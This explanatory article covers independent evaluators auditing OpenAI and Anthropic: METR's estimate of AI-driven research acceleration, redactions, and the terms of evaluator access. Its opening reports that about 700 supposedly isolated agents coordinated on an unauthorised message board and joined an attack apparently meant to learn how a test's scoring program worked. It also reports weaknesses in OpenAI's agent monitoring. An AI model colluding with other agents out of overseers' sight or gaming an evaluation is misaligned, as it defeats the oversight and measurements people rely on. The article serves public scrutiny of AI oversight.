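METR published the results of the outside investigation on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

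An investigator with only Hugging Face's records could have worked out which systems the attackers had reached. But she would have had trouble telling 700 cooperating agents from one agent running many programs, and she couldn't have known about the 500 or so agents that didn't take part. Those 500 matter for estimating how often such agents join an attack.

The evidence for the message counts is stronger than the evidence for the motive. The researchers could count messages from complete logs, but to infer a motive they also had to rely on what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of what influenced them. Running the agents again with the scoring rules visible would help check the motive by showing whether they still attacked anything, but the researchers couldn't query the main model involved.

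### Two researchers inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research also tried broader access. CNA reports that each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, who could use internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

Auditors found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the auditors had not verified the fixes.

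An incident can show outsiders that a company's monitoring has failed, but only after an agent has evaded it. Reading the code can reveal a weakness earlier. However, the findings from METR and Redwood's review were soon out of date. They assessed the version of OpenAI's monitoring system in place on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The public heard about the review on 22 October.

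OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this. They had also agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they would not be free to disclose the redactions. If the summary doesn't mention some part of the system, readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluators had no concerns about it or had concerns that OpenAI redacted. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

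### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's largest assessment concerned the pace of research at Anthropic. If AI speeds up AI development enough, dangerous new abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. In March, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the Risk Report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR could find fault with the argument by reading it carefully, but it needed Anthropic's data to make its own estimate.

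It got much of that data between 12 August and 29 October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it received:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- figures on training compute, efficiency and headcount
- internal surveys of how much AI helps each team
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

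Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. METR had broad outside-the-box access, but lacked even black-box access to the newest models. It chose its own methods of analysis, but Anthropic had taken the measurements.

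METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its staff disagreed, and the estimate of two is the view of most who worked on the project.

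The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the estimate may fall to 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

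The index also favours tasks with answers that a program can check. Anthropic could be getting much faster at producing models that solve such tasks, while those models improve more slowly at messier work. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. But it may instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

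### What the unreleased models added

With data on public models, it is hard to tell a single large improvement from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year. One exceptional model adds 5 points at once, and progress then continues at 10 points a year. Six months later the index is up 10 points, as it would be if the rate had doubled to 20 points a year. After a year, the gain is 15 points in the first case and 20 in the second, so telling them apart requires data from later models.

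The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of Anthropic's later, unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the date each became available to most of Anthropic's staff.

Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They make it less plausible, but the low end of METR's range, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate rose only from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

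About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. But METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and changed its mind after seeing the internal evidence.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is working at twice its old rate, this would mean it would be working at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

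Anthropic's employees give far higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The two estimates can both be right if AI speeds up only some of the work. If people do a fraction $f$ of their work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the overall speed-up is

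$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

This equals 2 when $f$ is about 55%. The rest of the work, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, would then take most of the time. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and METR calls these self-reports challenging to interpret.

Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little research on its own. METR saw some signs that this would change soon.

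### Two versions of the same risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. In the public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. In that version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

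METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

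In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagree about whether those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set itself as an early warning. METR thinks it plausible that they had.

This comparison is probably the clearest benefit of METR's access. Outsiders could have questioned the public report's wording, but they could not have known that the company's own estimate was so close to two.

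### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained further in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and said Anthropic was still weighing the decision.

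The safety argument for withholding evidence is plausible, because if one training method had produced much of the gain, publishing it would help every competitor. But Anthropic also profits from keeping such a method secret, so readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence it would have withheld for safety reasons alone.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. It also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot see which information changed METR's view.

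### A redacted audit is a secondhand report

METR saw Anthropic's internal figures, but everyone else has only METR's statement about them, with parts missing. This secondhand report is better than Anthropic's own because METR has less reason to want a particular answer, though readers still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

How badly a redaction misleads readers depends on what the auditor is allowed to say about it. Suppose an auditor has six worrying pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the worrying ones. Readers who don't know about the removal will see one worrying item and four reassuring ones. If the auditor can disclose that five items are missing, readers will know not to judge by the balance of what is left. If she can also publish her overall conclusion, they will learn whether the full set of evidence was worrying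 or reassuring on the whole.

In November, METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But these disclosures don't let anyone check METR's reasoning for mistakes. This matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. METR concludes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

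Filling redacted gaps with the worst plausible value, as the EPA does for missing sulphur dioxide readings, wouldn't help much. A regulator can replace a missing reading with a number, but a page of analysis about research methods has no obvious worst value. The rule would at least discourage companies from redacting more than they need to.

A second evaluator could provide a more useful check by reading the full 100-page report in confidence and saying publicly whether the conclusions follow. Mowshowitz goes further and wants Congress to obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. The second evaluator could catch errors in METR's reasoning but not in the benchmark scores, because both evaluators would have got the scores from Anthropic.

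### The continuing arrangements

McCandlish describes the assessment of Anthropic's research as separate from the longer-term arrangement the company announced on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for studying models' internals.

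CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms for METR at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports the terms for Apollo at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people, from October | Six people for four months |
| **Scope** | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
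| **Access** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess |
| **Redactions** | Narrowly defined; METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

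Both sets of terms are better for readers than those of the summer pilot at OpenAI, which didn't let evaluators disclose redactions on their own. Evaluators also have more time. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack for six days, which is at most 18 person-days of work. Six people working full-time at OpenAI for four months would have about 500 person-days.

Under one of its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Asking for corroboration is reasonable, and financial auditors don't rely on conversations alone either. But if an engineer said that her team had skipped a safety check, and there was no written record of it, OpenAI could keep the finding out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited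 its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. The first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, test saved versions of the model and read the monitoring records. This access gives METR the source-level measurements it lacked when it estimated the pace of research at Anthropic, but it won't learn about problems in other runs. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.

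Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may make the models safer, but an outsider should not treat it as an audit.

Access also varies at Anthropic, which is developing three tiers. METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

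### Does OpenAI's offer match its pledge?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements fall short of that pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

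OpenAI's own description supports the criticism. OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An evaluator with employee-level access could follow a lead from one training run into another, or from a model into a release decision, while one with access only to selected items has to ask OpenAI for more. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Mowshowitz hopes it will lead to the access Altman promised.

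Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. For example, METR doesn't have access to the model's architecture, so it may not be able to work out why the model behaves as it does.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have provided access and tokens, which let METR use their models for free. METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data for the November assessment.

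Donations remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR, a non-profit that specialises in examining AI companies, still can't do much of its work if they stop cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and according to the Reuters article carried by CNA, both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open.

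METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help because employees may be less frank when a manager is listening.

METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticising the company. Its unfavourable review came out in May, and by August Anthropic was giving it far more data. That is encouraging, but neither review threatened to stop a release. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate under a system that prevented plants from choosing them or setting their pay. METR has met the second condition by refusing payment, but AI companies still choose their auditors.
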